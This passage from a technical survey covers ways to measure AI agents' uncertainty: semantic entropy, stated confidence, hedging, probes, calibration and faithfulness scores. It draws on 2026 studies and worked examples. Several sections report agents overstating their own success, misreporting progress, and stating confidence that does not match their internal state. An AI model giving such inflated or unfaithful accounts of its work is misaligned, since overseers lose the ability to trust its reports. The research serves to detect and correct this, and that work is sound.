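*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) uses an entropy that is easier to compute, based on how often each type of action occurs in an ordinary log. This measures the variety of an agent's actions rather than its doubt. An agent that alternates between editing and testing gets the same score as a coin toss, even if it was certain at every step. Low entropy is just as hard to interpret, because it may come from focus or from rigidity.

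### Semantic entropy

Grouping by file works because the file name is easy to find in a command, but free text has no such label. A model asked for the capital of France might write "The capital of France is Paris" in four samples out of ten, "It's Paris" in four, and "The capital of France is Madrid" in two. The entropy is 1.05 if we count each wording separately, but 0.50 if we merge the two that mean Paris.

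Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, automates this merging. A second model checks, for each pair of answers, whether each one follows from the other. Answers that pass go into the same class C. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its samples s, and the entropy is taken over the classes:

p(C | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the samples s in C

SE(x) = −Σ p(C | x) ln p(C | x), summed over the classes C

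where x is the question. Without token probabilities, a developer can use the share of samples in each class, as in the Paris example. Lin and colleagues put the typical cost at about ten full answers, plus comparisons whose number grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair needs a check in both directions.

These comparisons are often wrong. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the usual tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Models that check whether one answer follows from another gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence with the same content. Such errors count one meaning as two and make the language model look unsure when it is not. General-purpose sentence encoders,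 which convert each sentence to a list of numbers, made the opposite mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to a correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed. Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder to compare only the fact that answers the question. With it, the best method reached an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest existing one. The encoder also processes each answer once instead of each pair.

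### When two actions are equivalent

Two sentences are equivalent if they mean the same thing, but two actions are equivalent if they have the same consequences for the task, which are hard to judge from the text of a command. Lin and colleagues point out that different database queries can return the same result, while identical calls to a web service can return different results if something changes between them. Whether two clicks on a web page are equivalent depends on what the agent is trying to achieve.

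Developers can at least run code and compare what it does. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike on every input, so *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) groups programs that give the same outputs on a set of test inputs. This grouping can miss differences that the tests don't reveal. For example, one version of reader.py might always read the day first, while another reads the month first unless that gives an impossible date. Both turn 13/04 into 13 April, but the first turns 03/04 into 3 April and the second turns it into 4 March. If every test date falls after the twelfth of the month, the two versions are grouped together and the semantic entropy doesn't reflect the difference.

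Grouping by file can also show disagreement that doesn't matter. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tests coding agents on bugs that need changes in several places, notes that equivalent patches for one bug may modify different files. The dates might be correct whether the agent fixed the format in settings.py or overrode it in reader.py. The entropy of 0.69 in "Two files" would then reflect a choice between two good repairs. Conversely, two samples that both edit reader.py count as agreeing even if their changes are incompatible.

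### Stated confidence and hedging

Verbalised confidence is the confidence that an agent states, in words or as a number, when someone asks for it. Getting it requires only one short question and access to the agent's text. The answer can depend on how the question is worded and when it is asked. Before a coding agent's run, Kaddour and colleagues had an agent explore the code, without permission to change it, and then estimate the probability of success. They asked again at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run, and at the end with the proposed repair in view. One version of the final question included an instruction to look for flaws first.

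The developer also has to specify what the confidence number refers to. In "Two files", an agent might be 50% sure that reader.py is the right file but 95% sure of fixing the fault, because it can test its repair and, if that fails, try settings.py.

Agents also express doubt without being asked, in their answers and in their reasoning. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes that "I am uncertain" should mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Such a hedge would express in words what repeated sampling measures. A model that hedges every answer equally has the same weakness as "Flat", the agent that reported 40% on every run.

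Hedges can also include the cause of the doubt, which a percentage cannot. Yona and colleagues contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". The first would suit "Ambiguous request" and lets the user see what to clarify. Collecting hedges takes no extra work when the agent writes them anyway, though turning phrases like "probably" into a score takes some interpretation. Both hedges and stated percentages may fail to match the model's internal confidence.

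### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. A simple probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. It needs little enough computation to run at every step, but the developer needs access to the model's internals and, for most probes, labelled examples to train on.

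The meaning of a probe's output depends on what the probe was trained to predict. Some probes predict whether a statement is true. Others separate questions that nobody could answer from those that a larger model could, which is close to separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The probes that Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024 predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model, without the usual ten samples. If a developer trained such a probe on actions grouped by file, it should give a high score in "Two files" and a low one in "Two phrasings".

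Much of the evidence for probes comes from factual questions. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and found none that tested whether a probe trained on such questions can predict which of an agent's actions are correct during a long run with tools.

### The three situations compared

The table shows what the signals in the example would look like if ten samples split evenly and the agent wrote no reasoning first, assuming that the agent reports its doubt accurately and the probe works as intended.

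| Signal | Two files | Two phrasings | Ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole command | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the file name | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Entropy over tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of samples that name the most common file | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by file | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence that the file is right | 50% | 95% | 50% |
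| Hedge | "The fault could be in either file" | None | "It depends which dates you mean" |
| Probe for semantic entropy | High | Low | High |

"Two files" and "Ambiguous request" differ only in the hedge. A developer could tell them apart by sampling again with clearer versions of the request, an approach that Lin and colleagues credit to Hou and colleagues (2024). In "Ambiguous request", all ten samples should name reader.py if the request specifies the dates the program reads, and printer.py if it specifies the dates the program prints. The entropy within each version would then be 0, so all of the original 0.69 came from the ambiguity. The request in "Two files" was already clear, so rewording it would leave the samples split.

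The agent might also miss one of the two meanings. If it always took "use day-first dates" to mean the dates it reads, every signal in the table could indicate as much confidence as in "Two phrasings".

### Errors that come from outside the model

Suppose the agent finds reader.py through a week-old search index, and a colleague has since moved the date code to a new file. Every sample could still name reader.py, because the model calculates its probabilities from text that includes the search result, and so all the samples start from the same false premise. The model's activations can't reveal that the result is out of date if nothing in its training or input reflects the change. Coding agents rely heavily on such results. In the runs that He and colleagues studied, 69% of the targets that an agent visited for the first time had already appeared in a tool's output.

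Xu and colleagues tested the effect of false tool results in their simulated shop, in some cases by replacing an order's true status with a false but valid one. Action entropy jumped at the next decision in a few of these cases, but its median change at every later decision was within 0.0011 of zero. The false status still changed the agent's most probable action 15 times, nine of them to an action that alters the shop's records and none to a tool that would check them again. When the tool returned an error message instead, 16 of 28 changes were to a checking tool. These results come from one model in one domain, and because the agent followed a fixed sequence of actions, they don't show how often it would have failed the task.

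A model can detect a false result that conflicts with something it has already read. Xu and colleagues also falsified a payment identifier and compared how probable the tool's output was with and without the agent's history. The false identifier stood out in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct one had already appeared in that history, and in none of the six where it had not. Without such a conflict, the agent has to look for outside evidence, for example by repeating the search or opening the file.

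### Five sources of uncertainty

Lin and colleagues distinguish five sources of uncertainty in agents and suggest responses to each:

- The task may be ambiguous, as in "use day-first dates". The agent should ask the user what they meant.
- The model may lack knowledge, for example about a date library released after its training. It should look up the missing fact or hand the decision to someone else.
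- Tools and the environment may supply stale, incomplete or contradictory information. The agent should repeat the query or check another source.
- Errors may accumulate. If the agent misreads the date format at the start, its later edits build on that mistake, which is one reason why confidence in single steps does not add up to confidence in the whole run. The agent should make a new plan or go back to a point before the error.
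- Other agents may pass on their mistakes. The system should weigh their claims by reliability, settle disputes and keep dissenting views on record.

Agreement between agents can be especially misleading. Suppose three reviewing agents each judge repairs correctly 80% of the time, and half of the repairs they review are right. If all three approve a repair independently, the odds that it is right are 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), a probability of about 98%. If two of them repeat the first one's verdict, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. A display showing "3 of 3 agree" would look the same in both cases. Lin and colleagues describe a method that tests whether each agent would have voted differently without its neighbours' messages, and discounts the votes that would have changed.

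The sources of uncertainty can overlap. Uncertainty about a tool is epistemic if the agent has not learned how reliable the tool is, and aleatoric if the tool fails at random. He and colleagues distinguish one more source, the randomness in the agent's own choices, and suggest addressing it by running the task several times and combining the results. They validated their method for separating this randomness from task ambiguity and missing knowledge only on synthetic data.

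A display that reads "50%" could reflect any of these sources, and a response that suits one may not help with another. Another search won't reveal which dates the user meant, and asking the user may not reveal that the search index is out of date. The signals below can help narrow down the source, but none can establish on its own whether a tool's result is true.

| Signal | Access and extra cost | Was the choice between actions close? | Why was the agent unsure? | Is the action or task likely to succeed? |
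|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Model's probabilities; almost no cost | Yes, at the token where the actions differ, unless earlier reasoning had settled the choice | No | Only indirectly |
| P(True) | Model's probabilities; one short call | No | No | Gives an estimate for a proposed answer or action |
| Agreement among samples | Text only; one extra run of the step per sample | Yes, with enough samples | Can reveal ambiguity if repeated with clearer requests | Only indirectly, since samples can agree on a mistake |
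| Semantic entropy | Text only in its simplest form; about ten samples plus comparisons | Yes, if the grouping suits the task | Can reveal ambiguity if repeated with clearer requests | Only indirectly, since samples can agree on a mistake |
| Verbalised confidence | Text only; one short question | If the question asks this | If the question asks this | Gives an estimate if the question asks for one |
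| Hedging | Text only; no cost beyond interpretation | Sometimes | Yes, if the hedge names a cause | Only indirectly |
| Probe | Model's activations; training first, then almost no cost | If trained to predict this | If trained to separate causes | If trained to predict success |

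## Testing whether confidence predicts success

A confidence signal is useful as a forecast only if it has matched the results of many earlier runs. For single answers, a developer can check this by comparing confidence figures with outcomes. Checking an agent takes more care because the signal changes during a run, runs differ in length, and the longest runs are often the ones that fail.

### A testing procedure

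The steps below combine a protocol from Lin and colleagues with the comparison of repeated attempts in Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026).

1. Collect runs with known outcomes. The result of the whole run is enough, so nobody has to label single steps as right or wrong. Run each task several times if possible. If the system normally stops a run when confidence is low, turn that off, or the signal will decide which runs enter the test.
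2. Record the signal at fixed checkpoints, such as steps 1, 10 and 20. "Halfway through the run" won't do, because nobody knows where halfway is until the run has ended.
3. Score each checkpoint separately. Count the runs that reached it, and subtract their success rate from their average confidence.
4. Fit a baseline that knows only the step number, and test it on runs that were not used to fit it.
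5. Report calibration and discrimination separately, for the signal and for the baseline.
6. Calculate uncertainty intervals by resampling whole runs, or whole tasks if there are several runs of each. The checkpoints within a run share one outcome, so they are not independent evidence.

Each checkpoint needs its own score because errors at different checkpoints can cancel when forecasts are pooled. Suppose an agent states 40% confidence at step 1 of every run, and again at step 20 if the run is still going. Of 100 runs, 54 succeed. Fifty runs reach step 20, and six of those succeed. The agent's confidence is therefore 14 points too low at step 1 and 28 points too high at step 20. But 60 of the 150 forecasts, or 40%, come from successful runs, so the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

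The baseline guards against crediting a confidence signal for a pattern that comes only from elapsed time. Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed at step 10 and the other half fail at a limit of 50 steps. A display that counts down from 50 uses no information about the task. If we pool all the steps, it still has an AUROC of 0.90, because high counts occur in every run and low counts only in failures. At each of the first 10 steps, all the runs show the same count, so the AUROC is 0.5. A confidence signal that tends to fall during every run would have a similarly high AUROC when pooled.

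The baseline must not use the run's final length. In one experiment by Lin and colleagues, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Giving the baseline the final length raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but a live display could not have used that information.

### Why step confidences cannot be multiplied

A developer cannot find the chance that a whole run succeeds by multiplying the confidence in each step, because that chance depends on whether failures fall in the same runs. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show that this holds even when the confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated. An agent takes two steps, and both succeed only if a fair coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 in each is perfectly calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the true chance that both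 succeed is 1/2. If instead one step succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, each confidence is still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the two steps never succeed together.

If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the coin example, the chance that both steps succeed is 1/4 + ρ/4, which is 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. Confidence in single steps contains no information about ρ. A correct product would use the chance that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, which for the coin is 1/2 × 1 when ρ is 1 and 1/2 × 0 when ρ is −1.

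The error is large in real runs. Lin and colleagues measured it in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. ALFWorld includes a planner that can calculate the distance to the goal, so they counted a step as correct if it did not increase that distance. For an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs reached that point without a wrong step. After 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. The product was too low because correct steps tended to occur in the same runs.

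That calculation used measured success rates. Multiplying stated confidences can err in the other direction, because overconfidence compounds. An agent that states 95% for steps that succeed 90% of the time is off by 5 points at each step. After 20 independent steps, the product of its confidences is 36%, while the true chance of success is 12%. In a companion experiment with chains of four questions, ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product over the whole chain.

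Multiplication also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, but agents can recover. In the ALFWorld runs that contained a wrong step, the agent got back to its earlier distance from the goal about 60% of the time. Yet at most 10% of these runs succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps spent undoing the damage. The agents' confidence in their first wrong step averaged about 85%.

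### Stated confidence against the step number

In their main experiments, completed in August 2026, Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed. Two models answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, with a limit of six steps per question. Two other models played ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. In the table, a gap is the average confidence at a given point in a run minus the success rate of the runs that reached that point, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

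| Model and task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 points | +29 points | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 points | +61 points | Above 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 points | +42 points | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 points | +83 points | 0.293 | 0.768 |

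All four agents were overconfident late in their runs. Successful runs tend to finish early, so most of those still going near the limit fail, and the agents did not lower their confidence enough to reflect this. The late gap between Gemini's confidence and its success rate is based on only 13 forecasts because its runs were so short.

Stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number. In ALFWorld the step number ranked runs far better, because a run that has reached step 40 will probably fail. Gemini's HotpotQA runs lasted only 2.7 steps on average, so the step number gave almost no information, and stated confidence ranked runs clearly better. With Qwen on the same questions, the difference was too small to be sure of. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is worse than guessing, because its forecasts tended to be higher for runs that failed.

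These results are weak evidence about today's best agents, because the long runs came from small open-weight models and the one frontier model did only short tasks. But the results do show that a developer cannot assume an agent's stated forecast adds any information beyond what a step counter provides.

Recalibration did not change this. Fitting it to all steps of Qwen's HotpotQA runs together reduced the ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed the late overconfidence. For Llama, it reduced the ECE to below 0.001 by replacing nearly every forecast with the same number. Lin and colleagues also varied how many labelled HotpotQA runs they used for the fit. Calibration usually improved with 25 runs and almost always with 200, but discrimination did not improve with any number.

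An agent's confidence in the next step and in the whole task can also be wrong in opposite directions. Late in the ALFWorld runs, the Qwen agent's confidence in single steps was 31 points too low, while its forecast for the whole task was 42 points too high. Testing one figure therefore provides little information about the accuracy of the other.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

Confidence can predict success simply because some tasks are easier than others. To separate task difficulty from what happens in a particular attempt, Hathidara (October 2026) compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. One of the agents tested was built on Qwen2.5-7B and had no training in forecasting. Its average confidence over the first three steps of its ALFWorld runs ranked tasks with an AUROC of 0.83. For attempts at the same task, the AUROC was only 0.61 (interval 0.52 to 0.70), and only 20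 tasks had both successes and failures to compare.

A developer may want to know why an agent failed today at a task it completed yesterday. If the agent's confidence reflects only how hard the task is, it will be about the same on both days and can't explain the failure.

Hathidara also found that the step number was a better predictor than stated confidence when all steps were pooled, but was no better than guessing within the first three. Early forecasts are therefore a fairer test of foresight. *Last Step Matters* (August 2026) studies agents that research hard questions on the web, and its title states the conclusion that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long tasks. The study covers stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement among samples. The agents often abandon one line of search for another, so doubt about the current line may have little to do with how the run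 ends.

### Coding agents before, during and after the work

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues reported tests of three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. For each model, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. This second agent could read the code but not run it. The results therefore measure how well a model judges work by a copy of itself, and the working agent might have given different estimates.

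| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| ECE before the work | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after a search for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

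After attempting the tasks, the models predicted success rates that were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. Before the attempts, Gemini predicted success 99% of the time on average, so its predictions could barely distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the attempts, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

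Seeing the finished repair did not help the agents rank the tasks by likelihood of success, and may have misled them. When asked to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, one agent first gave a 45% chance of success because the repair depended on an exact name that it could not look up. After it saw a plausible repair, its estimate rose to 82%, but the repair failed. For all three models, the AUROC was higher before the work than after it, but the intervals are wide. For GPT, they run from 0.50 to 0.75 before and from 0.46 to 0.70 after. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, too few to establish whether the earlier or later estimates are better.

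The models' confidence fell as they worked. Between 25% and 75% of the way through a run, the average estimate dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. It fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points against 38. GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 over this period while its AUROC stayed at 0.53, so its estimates got closer to the success rate but were no more useful for identifying failures. Gemini was an exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

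Asking the agent to look for bugs before it gave an estimate reduced overconfidence in all three models. The share of failed repairs given a confidence of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the agent did an ordinary review of a one-line change meant to make a library catalogue return an extra field, and gave it 85%. When asked to look for bugs, the agent found that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave 25%. The repair did fail, and the agent had given a reason for its low estimate that a developer could check.

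For GPT, however, the gain came from lowering all estimates by about the same amount. The instruction reduced them by 12 points on failed repairs and 11 points on successful ones, so the agent sounded more careful without getting better at telling good repairs from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which uses past results to fit a curve from stated confidence to the observed success rate, to the estimates from the ordinary review. This reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failed repairs than on successful ones, which rescaling alone could not reproduce, but neither difference was statistically significant.

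### Forecasts that change with experience

Earlier tests had also found overconfidence before an attempt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) reported forecasts by Llama, GPT and Claude models of their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and ranked tasks better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The models had to answer without hidden reasoning, because otherwise they could have solved a task before forecasting whether they would.

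Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, choosing the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Each success earned $1 and each failure lost $1, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn 50 cents per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at telling easy tasks from hard ones, but it had begun to use the ability it already had.

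For nearly every contract, a model accepted if its stated confidence was above a certain threshold and declined if it was below. This suggests that confidence influenced the decisions, but each model gave its confidence and its decision in the same reply, so it might have chosen a confidence figure to suit the decision.

To test longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues had ten model configurations work on 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier set than SWE-bench Pro. The working agent gave a new forecast after each of up to 70 tool calls. When a run ended early, its last forecast was reused for the later steps, so every step covered the same tasks and the step number gave no advantage. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence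 in runs that would succeed. It then fell below its starting value as they slowly gained confidence in the failing runs. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

Confidence thus rose during the work in these Claude runs but fell in those of Kaddour and colleagues. The models, the difficulty of the tasks and the questions all differed. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to review the partial record and say, among other things, whether there were signs of confusion. No one has tested which of these differences matters. Until someone does, a developer should compare a rise or fall only with those in other runs where the same agent answered the same question.

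### Models released since mid-2026

The newest measurements are in *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026). Eight models each attempted 100 household tasks in a simulator, such as washing one's face and then eating bread. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. Before, during and after each run, the model forecast which parts of the task would end up complete and gave a confidence level for that forecast. The AUROC here is the chance that a correct forecast received higher confidence than a wrong one. Most forecasts made during the runs predicted complete success.

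| Model | ECE before | AUROC before | ECE after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
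| MiMo-V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

The new models were still generally overconfident, but their confidence ranked forecasts much better than chance. The step number cannot explain the ranking before a run, when every run is at the same step. Task difficulty might, since the tasks ranged from a single gesture to chores with several parts. Difficulty might also explain the higher AUROCs, so they don't prove that the new models predict their own success better than the models Kaddour and colleagues tested on software. Showing that would require testing old and new models on the same tasks.

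Recalibration on other tasks reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of confidence estimates made before a run to between 0.07 and 0.13 for all eight models. Yang and colleagues suggest using the recalibrated estimates to decide when a person should check the robot's work, and warn against showing operators the raw ones.

The step-by-step records also show one way misplaced confidence builds up. After each action, the model reported whether it had made progress. When it reported progress and kept the same forecast, its confidence in that forecast rose on average. The rise was smaller when nothing had really changed, but it still occurred. In one run, the agent dropped its bread. The model took the empty hand as a sign that the agent had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor.

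### Signals other than stated confidence

Developers can also estimate success from the record of a run. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a method that summarises token probabilities over a whole run in 48 features and fits a simple model to predict the outcome. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard expert questions, the method's ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.656 for stated confidence. The AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so nearly all of the gain was in calibration. Some of the features describe the length of the run, which may predict failure on its own. The features are complete only when the run has ended.

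An outside model can read the record instead. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (October 2026) uses Qwen 3.8 27B to judge 609 runs on SWE-bench Verified by two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. When Qwen only stated a probability, its Brier scores were 0.24 for Codex and 0.23 for Claude Code. The agents succeeded in about 72% of runs, so a constant forecast of 72% would have achieved a better score of 0.20. A more structured method cut the ECE from 0.19 to 0.05 for Codex and to 0.11 for Claude Code. But for Claude Code the AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.54, close to guessing, so the better-calibrated probabilities were little help in choosing which of its repairs to inspect.

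The best results so far come from methods that use the model's internal representations. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (September 2026) compares these with methods that use token probabilities, in nine combinations of model and environment. An internal method had the best AUROC and the best Brier score in all nine, and a single average of token probabilities was the weakest at discrimination. The model's activations therefore contain information about eventual success that its output probabilities don't contain. A probe can use that information even if the agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

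## Testing whether confidence reflects what drives the decision

A confidence signal can predict success well without being faithful to what produced the behaviour. Three tests check faithfulness directly, and an agent can pass one and fail another.

| Question | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do the words match the model's own spread of answers? | Ask the same question many times and compare the conflicts among the answers with how sure the wording sounds | Whether the wording depends on the state that produces the spread |
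| Do the words match the model's internal state? | Read the state from the activations and compare it with the stated confidence | Whether the agent uses that state when it acts |
| Does changing that state change the behaviour? | Alter the activations and rerun the decision | Whether the state is an estimate of being right or something else |

### Comparing the words with repeated answers

Yona and colleagues set out two measures for each assertion A in a response. Intrinsic confidence is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it:

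intrinsic confidence(A) = 1 − (number of the k repeated answers that contradict A) / k

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to an assertion, judging only by its wording. In practice, another language model estimates this. A response's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence across its assertions.

Suppose a coding agent writes, "The fault is in reader.py, and I think it dates from the March release." Of ten repeated answers to the same question, one names another file and six name another release, so the intrinsic confidence is 0.9 for the file and 0.4 for the release. If a reader takes the wording to mean 0.95 and 0.7, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.3. Their average is 0.175, so the faithfulness is 0.825.

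The score doesn't depend on whether the agent is right. If all ten answers name the same wrong file, stating that answer without hedging is perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes". They argue that faithfulness is a more attainable goal than avoiding all errors, because a model whose confidence is 0.6 only has to detect that value and hedge to match, whether or not 0.6 is justified.

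A plain average over many responses can hide unfaithful wording, since a model that rarely contradicts itself gets a high score by always sounding sure. Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) corrects for this by sorting responses into B groups of equal width by intrinsic confidence and giving each group the same weight:

cMFG = (1/B) × Σ (average faithfulness in group b)

In the example below, three hypothetical models each answer 100 questions. "Blunt" always sounds certain and "Hedger" always sounds 50% sure. "Upbeat" sounds a little surer when its intrinsic confidence is higher, but always sounds too sure. The first five rows show decisiveness.

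| Intrinsic confidence | Number of answers | Blunt | Hedger | Upbeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Plain average of faithfulness** | | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| **cMFG** | | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

A cMFG above 0.5 is not enough to show that a model's decisiveness is related to its confidence, so a developer should also check whether decisiveness rises with intrinsic confidence. Yona and colleagues and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) both give 0.5 as the score of a model with no such relation, and Blunt does score 0.5. But Hedger scores 0.76, even though its wording is just as unrelated to its confidence. Upbeat is the only one of the three whose wording gives any clue to its confidence, yet it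 scores only 0.60.

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues reported scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models. These models usually sound sure even when their repeated answers to the same question conflict, so they resemble Blunt more than Hedger. Their low scores therefore do suggest that their wording is only weakly related to their confidence.

### Reasoning models and stated numbers

Models that reason at length before they answer write many more hedges, so one might expect them to express their confidence more faithfully. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the wording of each reasoning step and compared it with three estimates of the model's confidence, based on hidden states, token probabilities, and ten continuations sampled from the same point in the reasoning.

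The reasoning models generally scored between 0.64 and 0.78. Gani and colleagues scored them with a variant, cMFG*, that averages only over the confidence levels a model reaches, so these scores don't make them more faithful than the models in the 0.5 to 0.7 range. If those levels ran from 0.6 to 0.9, a model that always sounded 75% sure would score over 0.9. With the sampling estimate, the two main models averaged about 0.67, but the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence across whole reasoning traces was just 0.10.

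Training a model to reason can also make its tone more hesitant without lowering its confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version trained on long reasoning traces. On hard science questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while confidence estimated from hidden states rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. By this measure, a developer would have been wrong to read the added hesitation as greater doubt.

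The confidence ratings that models state have a similar problem. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open-weight models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, they compared each rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. The correlation was 0.48 when they averaged both figures over each combination of model, task and prompt, but only 0.135 on average across individual answers. A display of these ratings could therefore show fairly well which models and tasks go with high internal confidence, but barely help explain a particular action.

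Stated confidence and token probabilities correlate weakly partly because models trained to follow instructions often give high values on both for nearly everything, which leaves little variation to correlate. Zhang and colleagues compare stated confidence to a lossy channel that transmits only some of the internal signal. On one task, picking out humorous edits of names, the two measures agreed unusually well, although the models often chose wrongly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both measures may have tracked how familiar a name looked.

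### Is repeated sampling only a proxy?

An obvious objection to cMFG is that it repeatedly samples what a model writes instead of measuring its internal confidence directly. The spread of the answers also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. Suppose a model gives reader.py a probability of 0.6 and settings.py 0.4. It names reader.py 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% of the time at 0.5, and every time at 0. The measured intrinsic confidence therefore rises from 0.6 to 1 as the temperature falls from 1 to 0, even though the model itself has not changed.

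The results of Gani and colleagues support the objection. When they used token probabilities instead of sampling, the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence rose from 0.10 to 0.63 on the same traces. A model could therefore look moderately or barely faithful depending on the estimate. Gani and colleagues suggest that a model may have no single internal uncertainty for its words to express.

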